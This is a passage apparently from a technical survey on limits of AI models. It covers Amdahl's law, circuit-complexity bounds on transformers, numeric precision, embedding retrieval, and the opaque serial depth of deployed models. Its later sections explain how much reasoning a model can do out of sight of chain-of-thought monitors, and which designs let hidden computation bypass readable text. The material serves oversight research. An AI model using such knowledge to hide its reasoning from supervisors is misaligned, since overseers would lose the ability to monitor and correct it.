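Cheaper operations can also fail to help when a task needs them done in sequence. A developer who buys a thousand processors can run a thousand times as many operations per second, but only by running them in parallel.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how serial steps limit the speed-up from adding processors. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are steps that must happen in order. Ten processors can do the other 95 hours of work in 9.5 hours, so the job takes 14.5 hours and runs 6.9 times as fast. A hundred processors cut the total to 5.95 hours, a speed-up of 16.8. Even with a million, the job takes slightly more than 5 hours, so the speed-up never reaches 20. In general, if a share s of the work is serial, p processors give a speed-up of 1/(s + (1 − s)/p), which stays below 1/s.

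John Gustafson replied in 1988, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, that people with bigger machines usually enlarge the problem to fill the time they have, rather than run the same job faster. A forecaster with a hundred processors might keep the 100-hour schedule and use a finer map of the weather. If the serial part still takes 5 hours, the hundred processors can do 9,500 hours of work in the other 95. One processor would need 9,505 hours for the whole job, so the speed-up is about 95.

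Amdahl's formula gives the same answer with the new serial share, which has shrunk from 5% to about 0.05%. Amdahl held the problem size fixed, while Gustafson held the running time fixed. Gustafson's reply also depends on the serial part staying roughly constant as the problem grows. That condition fails if a finer map requires more time steps, because each step depends on the last.

Running a language model involves both parallel and serial work. A company with a million users can serve them all at once by spreading them over more chips. Extra chips help much less when a single user is waiting for a 10,000-token chain of thought, because the model must generate each token before it can start the next.

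Liu and colleagues extend Amdahl's point to AI with the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and predicting physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input size, and inherently serial otherwise. No one has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time is inherently serial, though most theorists believe such problems exist.

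One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules describe the whole system. Those eight rules are still enough to carry out any computation. Under the same assumption, nobody can in general find a cell's state at the thousandth step much faster than by working through the steps before it.

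This definition counts some problems as parallel even though a transformer of fixed depth probably can't solve them in one forward pass. Tracking the A5 shuffles is one such problem. It counts as parallel because enough processors can merge the shuffles in pairs in about log n rounds. A developer can therefore overcome some depth limits without giving up much parallelism, whereas Rule 110 would need far more layers or far more tokens.

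In some experiments, adding serial steps improved performance more than adding parallel computation. On one simulated humanoid robot, a network with eight layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. On mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. These results don't establish that the tasks are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough.

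Running a model many times in a row doesn't guarantee useful serial work either. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise over many steps, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the network behind each step lies in TC0, the whole model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. The process converges to one fixed distribution, so a constant number of steps gets close enough to the answer. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an answer whose complexity doesn't grow with the input.

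The hypothesis challenges the idea of a single budget of operations, but not the claim about functions. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) trains inherently serial models and describes them as close to a worst case for current hardware, because they spend much of their time moving data and launching small pieces of work.

### Number formats

Chips round numbers, which weakens the premise that a function stays the same on every machine. Suppose a layer counts the 1s in its input by adding them one at a time in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips. The format keeps eight significant binary digits, but 257 needs nine, so it rounds back to 256 and the count stops there. In half precision, another 16-bit format, the count stops at 2,048. In the usual 32-bit format, it stops at about 16.8 million, well above what a million-token input could reach. Many chips avoid the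 problem by adding in a wider format than they use to store numbers.

TC0 bounds a forward pass when the bits per number grow with log n, and AC0 bounds it when the bits stay constant and the machine rounds after every addition. The two classes differ only in that TC0 can count. *Ceiling of a Task* therefore ties its measure of how serial a task is to a choice of precision. A task can be impossible in one pass at constant precision but possible when precision grows with log n.

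So a change in the hardware's number format can change a limit that theorists call architectural. One can keep the premise by treating the format as part of the architecture, but then changing the format changes the architecture, and the old limit may not apply.

This exception is limited because the TC0 bound holds at any practical precision. A wider number format won't let one pass track the A5 shuffles at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. Shor found a similar dependence on precision in quantum computing. He wrote that if the imprecision of each quantum operation stays constant as problems grow, nobody knew how to make a quantum computer more powerful than an ordinary one with random numbers. Error correction became the solution, and it accounts for most of the physical qubits in the estimates for breaking RSA-2048.

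### Operations per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model's design limits which tasks it can do by fixing how many operations it performs on a prompt of a given length. Attention over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes about N² × d operations. On their system, a Llama model with three billion weights performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, however hard the task. They argue that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than it performs. Their theorem states that if a prompt of length N contains a task of cubic or higher complexity in some n smaller than N, a language model, or an agent that uses one, will "unavoidably hallucinate". They count answers that are right by accident as hallucinations.

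The argument is partly correct, because a fixed number of operations cannot complete a task that requires more, on any chip. But the theorem goes well beyond what the argument supports. For n = 16, a cubic task takes about 4,000 steps, far fewer than 109 billion. The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more time than others as inputs grow, but doesn't show that any particular example is such a problem.

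Two of the paper's examples are weak. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ steps, but writing the matrices into the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens. The square of the prompt length, N², is then at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³, so the task falls inside the supposed bound. For the shortest route through 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the exact answer in roughly 400 million steps by building up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities.

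They also conclude that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take as much computation as solving. That is true of some tasks, but anyone can check the factors of an RSA number with one multiplication. Checking a product of two n × n matrices also takes fewer steps than computing it. The checker multiplies both sides of the equation AB = C by a random list of 0s and 1s, which takes about n² steps, and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so ten independent tests will all miss it less than once in a thousand times.

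More importantly, the count covers only one reading of the prompt, while a model performs another pass for every token it writes. At the measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, a 10,000-token chain of thought adds at least 64 trillion operations. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra computation helps, partly because a single step of the reasoning may be too complex for one pass. Li and colleagues' construction avoids this problem for any task that a circuit of manageable size can solve, because the model has to compute only one gate per token.

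Their other reason is that reasoning models' token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. This is plainly true of some tasks. A model that wrote one token for each of the 20-city routes, at a hundred tokens a second, would need about 19 million years. But this is a computational limit, and a better algorithm or a faster machine raises it.

Tools extend the limit further. A model can write Held and Karp's method as a short program, and an ordinary laptop can run the 400 million steps outside the model in seconds or minutes. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than a single model, and they mention composite systems as a way to reduce the problem. But their theorem includes agents, which commonly have such tools.

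## Experiments that test predicted architectural limits

The proofs about circuits of fixed depth don't give the input length at which a particular model starts to fail. To test whether a bound matters at ordinary sizes, researchers can derive it first, turn it into a numerical prediction, and then train or probe models on a task where the prediction applies. Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments went in the opposite direction, from observed failures to a supposed limit. If models fail where the bound predicts, the bound matters in practice for that task. But researchers mostly choose artificial tasks, because bounds are easier to calculate for them, so even a successful prediction doesn't show whether useful tasks have the same structure.

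### The ceiling of a task

*Ceiling of a Task* contains the most detailed predictions of architectural limits. It defines a task's ceiling as the highest average accuracy that any threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. One forward pass of a transformer is such a circuit, and so is any fixed number of passes, because their depths add up to a fixed total.

The word problem has a known ceiling for each of these groups:

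| Group | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of a ring with 60 places | 1/60 | 1 |
| Even rearrangements of four objects, combined with turns of a five-place ring | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5, all rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5, the even rearrangements of five objects | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The ceiling for S5 is twice the accuracy of guessing because a circuit can count the odd rearrangements in a sequence. The count shows whether the result is even or odd, which leaves 60 candidates instead of 120. The ceilings for S5 and A5 apply to long sequences and depend on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

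Suppose a model writes a chain of thought, and someone replaces it with text that doesn't depend on its contents, such as a row of filler tokens. The passes that produced the chain no longer affect the answer. Only a fixed number of passes still do, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, and the model can only guess on long A5 sequences. This holds for any training method, and also if the model reasons in internal numbers instead of text.

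A related theorem limits how far the chain can be shortened. If a chain raises accuracy on A5 from 1/60 to 1, no computation of fixed depth can generate chains that closely resemble it. A developer therefore can't compress the reasoning into a fixed number of tokens or internal steps without losing accuracy on long sequences.

### Small transformers on shuffles

To test these predictions, the researchers trained transformers with two, four and eight layers on sequences of 8 to 256 moves. Some models learned to write down the running result after each move. On A5, these models reached 100.0% accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, compared with 1.67% for guessing.

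This matches the prediction, but accuracy also fell to chance on the two groups whose ceiling is 1. Training a model to read its answer from a chain does not teach it another method, so it fails without the chain whether or not one pass could do the task.

Models trained without a chain provide a better test. The researchers gave these models the correct running result as a target at every position, so a weak training signal couldn't explain a failure. On A5, accuracy collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 moves with four, while the eight-layer model still scored 88.6% at 64. In one pass, the two-, four- and eight-layer models reliably tracked about the first 8, 30 and 110 moves. Each doubling of the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of moves tracked, but three depths are too few to show whether this growth would keep up with the exponential growth that Merrill and Sabharwal's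 construction allows.

Several other results show how easily a failure of training can pass for a ceiling:

- On the group that combines four objects with a five-place ring, models without a chain reached only 25% at 128 moves, although the ceiling is 1. They worked out the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed among the four remaining candidates.
- When the researchers trained a model to predict only whether an S5 result was even or odd, and scored only its final answer, it did no better than a coin toss. Even 120,000 training steps didn't help, compared with 6,000 to 16,000 in the main experiments. One pass can compute this, and models did learn it when they had a target at every position.
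- At 256 moves, the training budget was too small even for the 60-place ring.

The even-or-odd result is a useful warning, because the failure withstood a large increase in computation and still wasn't architectural.

The researchers also trained models to write only every second result, every fourth, and so on. The models did no better than guessing with any of these shortened chains. The theorems don't predict this for a chain of half the length, since such a chain still grows with the input. A four-layer model that can track about 30 moves in one pass should also be able to combine two, so training is again the more likely explanation.

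The parity results were surprising in the opposite direction. Models without chain of thought scored at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, at lengths from 8 to 256, so the AC0 bound on parity evidently doesn't matter at these lengths.

With a chain, a four-layer transformer followed 128 moves without a measurable error. This is also hard to reconcile with Guo's ceiling of 19 to 31 reasoning steps, at least if each written result counts as a step.

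Lyu and colleagues looked for the same boundary in image models. They report that the models' internal representations stay faithful for transformations whose order doesn't matter, but degrade for longer combinations of 3D rotations. Their encoder never has to combine the rotations, so the degradation, even if real, isn't evidence for the depth bound.

### Reasoning models without their chains

*Ceiling of a Task* tested larger models on a version of the A5 problem written in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, listed a sequence of rotations and explained what each rotation does. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, gave the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations, 29% after eight and 4% after sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, no model scored above 3%.

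The researchers had expected filler to do almost no harm on the two groups whose ceiling is 1, but it did about as much harm there as on A5. Four rotations are also too few for the depth bound to explain the failure, because a small four-layer transformer can learn to track about 30. Apparently the models work through the sequence in text for every group and haven't learned to do it in one pass.

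The team then tested four models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and AIME, an American mathematics competition. They let the models finish their reasoning, replaced it with filler, and forced an immediate answer. The filler lowered the models' scores on MATH-500 by between 52 and 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and by 69 on the 2025 AIME.

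Without a chain, the models solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most, but the share of problems that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant across model sizes.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which suggests that the models can usually find the sentence that gives the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as erasing them all. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves.

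These tests show that the models rely on their chains of thought, but not that the problems require one. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on competition mathematics without a chain. The measured accuracy is only a lower bound, and accuracy also fell to the level of guessing on the controls where a perfect score was possible without a chain. To show that AIME problems have the same structure as the A5 shuffles, someone would have to prove a bound for them or try hard to train a model to solve them in one pass and fail.

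### How many outputs a prompt can select

Numerical precision imposes a different limit from depth. A model that always picks the most likely next token produces one output per prompt, so it cannot produce more outputs than the number of prompts it can distinguish. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) calculate a bound on this number in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* If a prompt consists of m lists of d numbers, each number lies between −r and r, and the model ignores differences smaller than ε, it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ sequences of n tokens. Once Vⁿ exceeds this bound, there are some sequences the model cannot produce. Each further token divides the upper bound on the share of sequences it can produce by V.

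For example, suppose each list holds 1,000 numbers, each number has 65,536 distinguishable values, and the vocabulary also has 65,536 tokens. A prompt of one list can then select at most as many outputs as there are sequences of 1,000 tokens, so it can reach at most one in 65,536 of the sequences with 1,001 tokens. A prompt of two lists can select at most as many outputs as there are sequences of 2,000 tokens.

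A faster chip does not change this threshold, but a different number format does. If each number had only 256 distinguishable values, the threshold in the example would fall to 500 tokens.

To test the formula, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models from four families and searched for prompts that would make them write a given text exactly. The search could set the numbers in the prompt freely, even if they didn't correspond to any words. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of lists in the prompt. The search succeeded at greater lengths for passages from books than for random strings, probably because the model can exploit the passages' structure.

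The formula predicted the shape of the results better than their exact values. Across seven models, the predicted length per list was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured one. A more careful estimate, which accounts for the region that real lists occupy and how unevenly tokens divide it, reduced the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. Even with this correction, the paper's claim that the bound is tight to within a factor of ten fails for two of the seven models. Part of the gap may come from the search, which can miss prompts that exist.

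Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit for prompts of any length under a stronger assumption about precision, and link it to failures at copying. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer strings. Accuracy was near 100% on short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models.

The theoretical limit is far too high to explain this. It grows exponentially with the length of the lists, and already exceeds 2⁴⁹⁰ tokens for lists of 500 numbers with only two distinguishable values per number. A simpler explanation is that the models had not been trained on longer strings. Meyer and colleagues leave a numerical test of this second limit to future work.

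### Copying from a fixed-size state

The same kind of counting gives a much tighter limit for state-space models, whose running summary of the input has a fixed size. A 16,000-bit summary has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values, which is the number of 1,000-token sequences that a vocabulary of 65,536 allows. Beyond that length, some different sequences must produce the same summary, so the model cannot copy them all correctly.

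Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit of this kind and showed that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. In their experiments, which agreed with the theory, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models and generalised better. Pretrained transformers also far outperformed pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their context. Natural text is more predictable than random strings, so the bound alone doesn't determine how large the difference will be in ordinary use.

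The counting argument doesn't apply in the same way to later hybrids, such as the models in *Olmo Hybrid*, because their attention layers keep an entry for every token. Those entries take up more memory as the input grows, so a hybrid replaces an architectural limit with a computational one. Switching to a hybrid changes the model's design but doesn't require a new kind of chip.

### Search with one vector per document

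Many search systems represent each document and each query as a vector, a list of d numbers. They score a document by multiplying its vector and the query's entry by entry and adding the products, then return the k documents with the highest scores. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how large d must be for every possible set of k documents to be the result of some query.

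The proof assumes that every vector has length 1 and that each returned document scores at least 2γ higher than each rejected one. If S and T are different sets, with document i only in S and document j only in T, then i must score at least 2γ higher than j on the query for S and at least 2γ lower on the query for T. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart. This means that balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. By volume, the larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them, so d must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets.

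The table gives the smallest d that the bound allows when γ is 0.1, a value Weller and colleagues consider typical.

| Documents | Any 2 | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers per vector, and the longest vectors in research have about 4,096. The number of documents matters much less than the size of the set. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) likewise finds that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

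Weller and colleagues also tested the best case by fitting the vectors directly to the correct answers, without using any text. They needed more than 18 numbers per vector to return every pair of documents from a set of 100, although the theoretical minimum is 4. A curve fitted to small cases suggests that 768 numbers would be enough for every pair among 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 for every pair among 250 million.

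Leading embedding models failed on LIMIT, a dataset of simple statements such as "Jon likes apples" and queries such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each query, and all the answers come from the same 46 of the dataset's 50,000 documents.

The dimension bound doesn't explain why, because by Weller and colleagues' own extrapolation, 768 numbers would cover every pair in a collection more than thirty times as large. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 datasets, including LIMIT, by keeping the document vectors fixed and searching directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly every dataset, suitable query vectors could find at least 95% of the right documents, but the trained models that turn queries into vectors rarely found more than half.

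On LIMIT, a model with 2,560 numbers per vector learned its training queries perfectly after further training but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries. Every correct document had also appeared in training. A model that keeps several vectors per document and can match query words to document words directly found 99.8%.

A change of architecture therefore solved the problem by overcoming a failure of training rather than the limit in the theorem. The vectors could represent the answers, but training didn't find the rule that connects queries to them. Wikum and colleagues prove that such a rule can be computationally hard to learn. They construct a task that a small network could do perfectly, but any learner that sees only aggregate statistics of the training data would need exponentially many of those statistics to beat random guessing. They don't show that LIMIT is such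 a task. They also fine-tuned for only 3,000 steps, so a better method might still succeed with one vector per document.

Dimension does seem to matter when vectors are short. In *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, easy queries needed 32 numbers per vector and hard ones needed 256. A manual review of 500 failed searches attributed 40.2% of them to too small a dimension.

### A rule missing from the training data

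Experiments have refuted some supposed architectural limits, including the claim that transformers can only interpolate. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Andy Gray of the company Kortical tests this claim on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, so eight three-cell patterns define the whole rule.

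Gray left out one of the eight three-bit patterns by never scoring the model's predictions for cells with that pattern during training. Changing any one of the three bits turns an odd count into an even one, so the three most similar patterns all have the opposite result, and interpolating from them is certain to give the wrong answer.

The model still had indirect evidence about the missing pattern. It had to predict four time steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so a wrong value for the missing pattern caused errors in later predictions that did count. The model had to infer the missing value from its effects on later steps, and two time steps already contain enough information to work it out.

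A two-layer transformer managed this, but not reliably. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. On a larger rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the model predicted several steps ahead, and none did when it predicted only one step ahead.

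This single-author experiment used very small models, but the change from 50 to 220 passes shows that a failure can be misleading. Nine in ten runs failed at 50 passes, so anyone who stopped there could have mistakenly blamed the design.

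## Serial depth in deployed models, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers with more layers could track more shuffles in one pass. Deployed language models also have a fixed number of layers, and in March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for calculating how many successive steps those layers allow. This quantity, which they call opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can carry out between one readable piece of text and the next. The calculation needs only the model's design, so we can use it to follow one architectural limit through several generations of hardware.

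### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A result can move up the grid, or up and to the right, but it returns to the bottom only as a written token. A path through a 60-layer model therefore crosses at most 60 layers before the model writes a token, however long the text is. Korbak and colleagues concluded that a transformer must write down part of its reasoning whenever a task needs more successive steps than one pass provides.

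This matters to people who supervise AI systems, because they can read a chain of thought for signs of trouble. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else being equal, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers. The argument covers only long reasoning, because a plan short enough for one pass doesn't have to appear in the text.

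Other designs open other routes through the grid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the bound on depth grows for each, with L layers, T tokens and lists of D numbers:

| Design | Routes for a hidden result | Bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up, or up and to the right | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | Up, or to the right one token at a time | (L + T) × log D |
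| Latent reasoning for N steps | Also back down to the first layer | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Stored internal numbers that the model rereads and rewrites | Also from one query to the next | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

### Counting the steps

The count works the same way for real models as it did for the toy network with nine steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark the input and output tokens as readable, follow every path from one readable point to the next, and take the length of the longest. They did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google publishes.

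| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at the longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 to 20 steps.

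These figures are upper bounds. Someone might find a shallower circuit for the same function, and a trained model may use far fewer steps than its design allows. They are still useful to a supervisor, who wants to know the most hidden reasoning a model could do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that produces such bounds in seconds from a model's code. Its results are about 28% higher than the hand counts because it misses shortcuts such as folding an added constant into a longer sum. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower, but much of this gap comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in their example and 48 in the Gemma model.

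### A formula for depth

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the products and applying a cutoff is therefore one step, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count three.

They work through Gemma 3 1B as an example. In 22 of its layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each takes 73 steps. The other four layers cover the whole text and take 79 steps each. Choosing the output token takes another 32, for a total of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 4,490 by hand for the same model, so a depth figure is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses.

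For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation, in which the half-brackets mean rounding up:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. Each layer has four successive sums over roughly d numbers, and attention also sums contributions from all S tokens. The 17 accounts for a shorter sum inside attention and some single operations.

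A model with 60 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers might process a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of 4,096 and 131,072 are 12 and 17, so each layer takes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps and the whole model takes 60 × 82 = 4,920.

| Change to the design | Depth | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,920 | |
| Twice the text length | 4,980 | 1.2% |
| Twice the width | 5,160 | 4.9% |
| Twice the layers, or the whole stack run twice | 9,840 | 100% |

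The formula doesn't include chip speed. More chips allow a wider model, but doubling the width adds only 240 steps. To change the serial depth much, a developer has to add layers, repeat them, or pass information back to the first layer in a form other than readable text.

Deciding what counts as readable is the hardest part of the definition. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers also must not add new tokens without a human meaning, or train the model to use the old ones as a code for some other kind of data. These conditions don't cover changes that ordinary training makes to the text, so a chain of thought that turns into gibberish still counts as readable. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's chain of thought.

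### Slow growth and two exceptions

Among models with public weights that use a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They don't know the depths of closed models but would be surprised if any exceeded 34,000. Developers have mostly added serial steps by letting models write longer chains of thought.

In these models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. A common rule for efficient training is to increase that number in proportion to the square root of training computation. Under that rule, depth grows with the eighth root of computation, so doubling depth takes 256 times as much computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would rise by 22% a year and double every three to four years.

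More computation therefore raises this architectural limit, but only indirectly and slowly, because developers who can afford larger models tend to make them somewhat deeper. Better chips account for only part of the fivefold growth, since some of it comes from bigger budgets.

Two recent models have much more depth per layer than the rest. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers includes two procedures that repeatedly rescale a small table of 16 numbers. Each procedure adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, because a calculation on 16 numbers without trained weights can't contain dangerous reasoning. Ignoring these procedures shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long calculations run alongside them. Sheffield and colleagues note that each procedure would count as a single step if steps could take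 256-bit inputs instead of 32-bit ones.

The other exception, Kimi-K3, is harder to dismiss. Some of its layers carry a running state from token to token instead of using standard attention. Chips usually update this state one token at a time, so the chain of updates looks as long as the text. But Sheffield and colleagues note that a much shallower calculation gives the same result, because the updates can be merged in pairs over successive rounds. They measure depth using this shallower calculation, which puts Kimi-K3 only moderately above a comparable transformer. They find the increase somewhat concerning, though less so than if the same depth came from extra layers.

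### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token, feeding the block's output back in as input each time. Sheffield and colleagues calculate its serial depth by multiplying the depth of the block by the number of passes. A 60-layer block that runs twice has the depth of a 120-layer model but stores only 60 layers of weights.

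An ordinary model's depth is fixed once training begins, but a looped model's depth can depend on a setting. Some looped models work with more loops than they usually had in training. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards.

Larger models have used fewer loops, according to a survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from early September 2026. Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, which has 20 billion weights and uses about two billion per token, used two. In one set of small experiments, plain looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train with 12. An AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so the details need checking.

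The same post quotes an estimate that running a block twice made a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many weights, so a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights would perform like an ordinary one with ten trillion. If the whole stack runs twice, however, each token takes twice as many operations, which would be enough to run an ordinary model with twice the weights. If this second-hand figure is right, looping saves memory but uses computation less efficiently than adding weights.

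The survey also describes experiments in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth. Each doubling of the loops then brings the same gain but takes twice as much additional computation as the last. If larger models behave the same way, the price of computation will keep loop counts low, and cheaper computation would allow more loops. Loopie's developers present their model as overcoming the older finding that, for the same computation, adding weights helps more than adding loops, but they too stopped at two loops.

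### Reasoning in internal numbers

Latent reasoning increases serial depth further because it lets a result return to the first layer without becoming text. COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, feeds the last layer's list of numbers back in where a token would normally go. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps, Sheffield and colleagues count 1,000 times the depth of one pass, which is a depth of 4.92 million for the 60-layer example.

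A full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, can write text and also carry internal numbers from each forward pass to the next. Writing text doesn't reduce its serial depth, because the longest path of computation can bypass the text. Over 131,072 tokens, a model with the dimensions in the example could reach a depth of about 645 million.

Because a latent reasoner gains opaque depth with every pass, its limit on depth is computational, and faster chips do help.

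It isn't always obvious whether a design belongs in this group. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes many tokens at once and refines them in rounds, carrying internal numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a depth bound of 608,016 if nobody can read those numbers and 23,571 if people can, a difference of a factor of about 26. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235. (These figures come from an automated count for 256,000 tokens, so they can't be compared with Redwood's 17,000.) The Google DeepMind researchers argue that it is often possible to work out what the numbers encode. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

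A model's opaque depth stays the same if it keeps notes in text, summarises its own text or sends written messages to other models. If it stores internal numbers and reads them later, or sends them to other models, the longest chain of such transfers sets the depth.

### Tasks done without a chain of thought

Depth measures only how many serial steps are possible, so researchers test what models can do in those steps by forbidding a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Gould et al., June 2026) uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person typically needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and similar models, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

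That is much faster than the 22% a year that Sheffield and colleagues project for depth. One explanation is that a little extra depth makes a large difference. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports from the same study that having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 22% more depth a year would produce about three quarters of a doubling a year. But deeper models usually also have more weights and more training, and the post says the estimate has several confounders.

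Better training is another explanation. A model can learn to use its layers more efficiently, or to recall something that a person would have to work out. The three-minute figure measures how long the task takes a person, which is a poor guide to the number of steps inside the model. Models can therefore improve a lot without getting deeper.

Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may fail the test because it doesn't make full use of a single pass when asked for an immediate answer. Fine-tuning can bring out more ability, but with enough of it, researchers may be teaching the model something new instead of measuring what it could already do.

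### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was a looped transformer similar in design to Huginn. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the site also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Korbak and Balesni, who led the paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, made similar statements.

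Pachocki's sentence confirms a bound on depth but doesn't confirm that Astra has loops. In the later version of their paper, Sheffield and colleagues still attribute the claim that it does to "some reporting". The post's guess that Astra runs three or four loops rests only on the reasoning that one round is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

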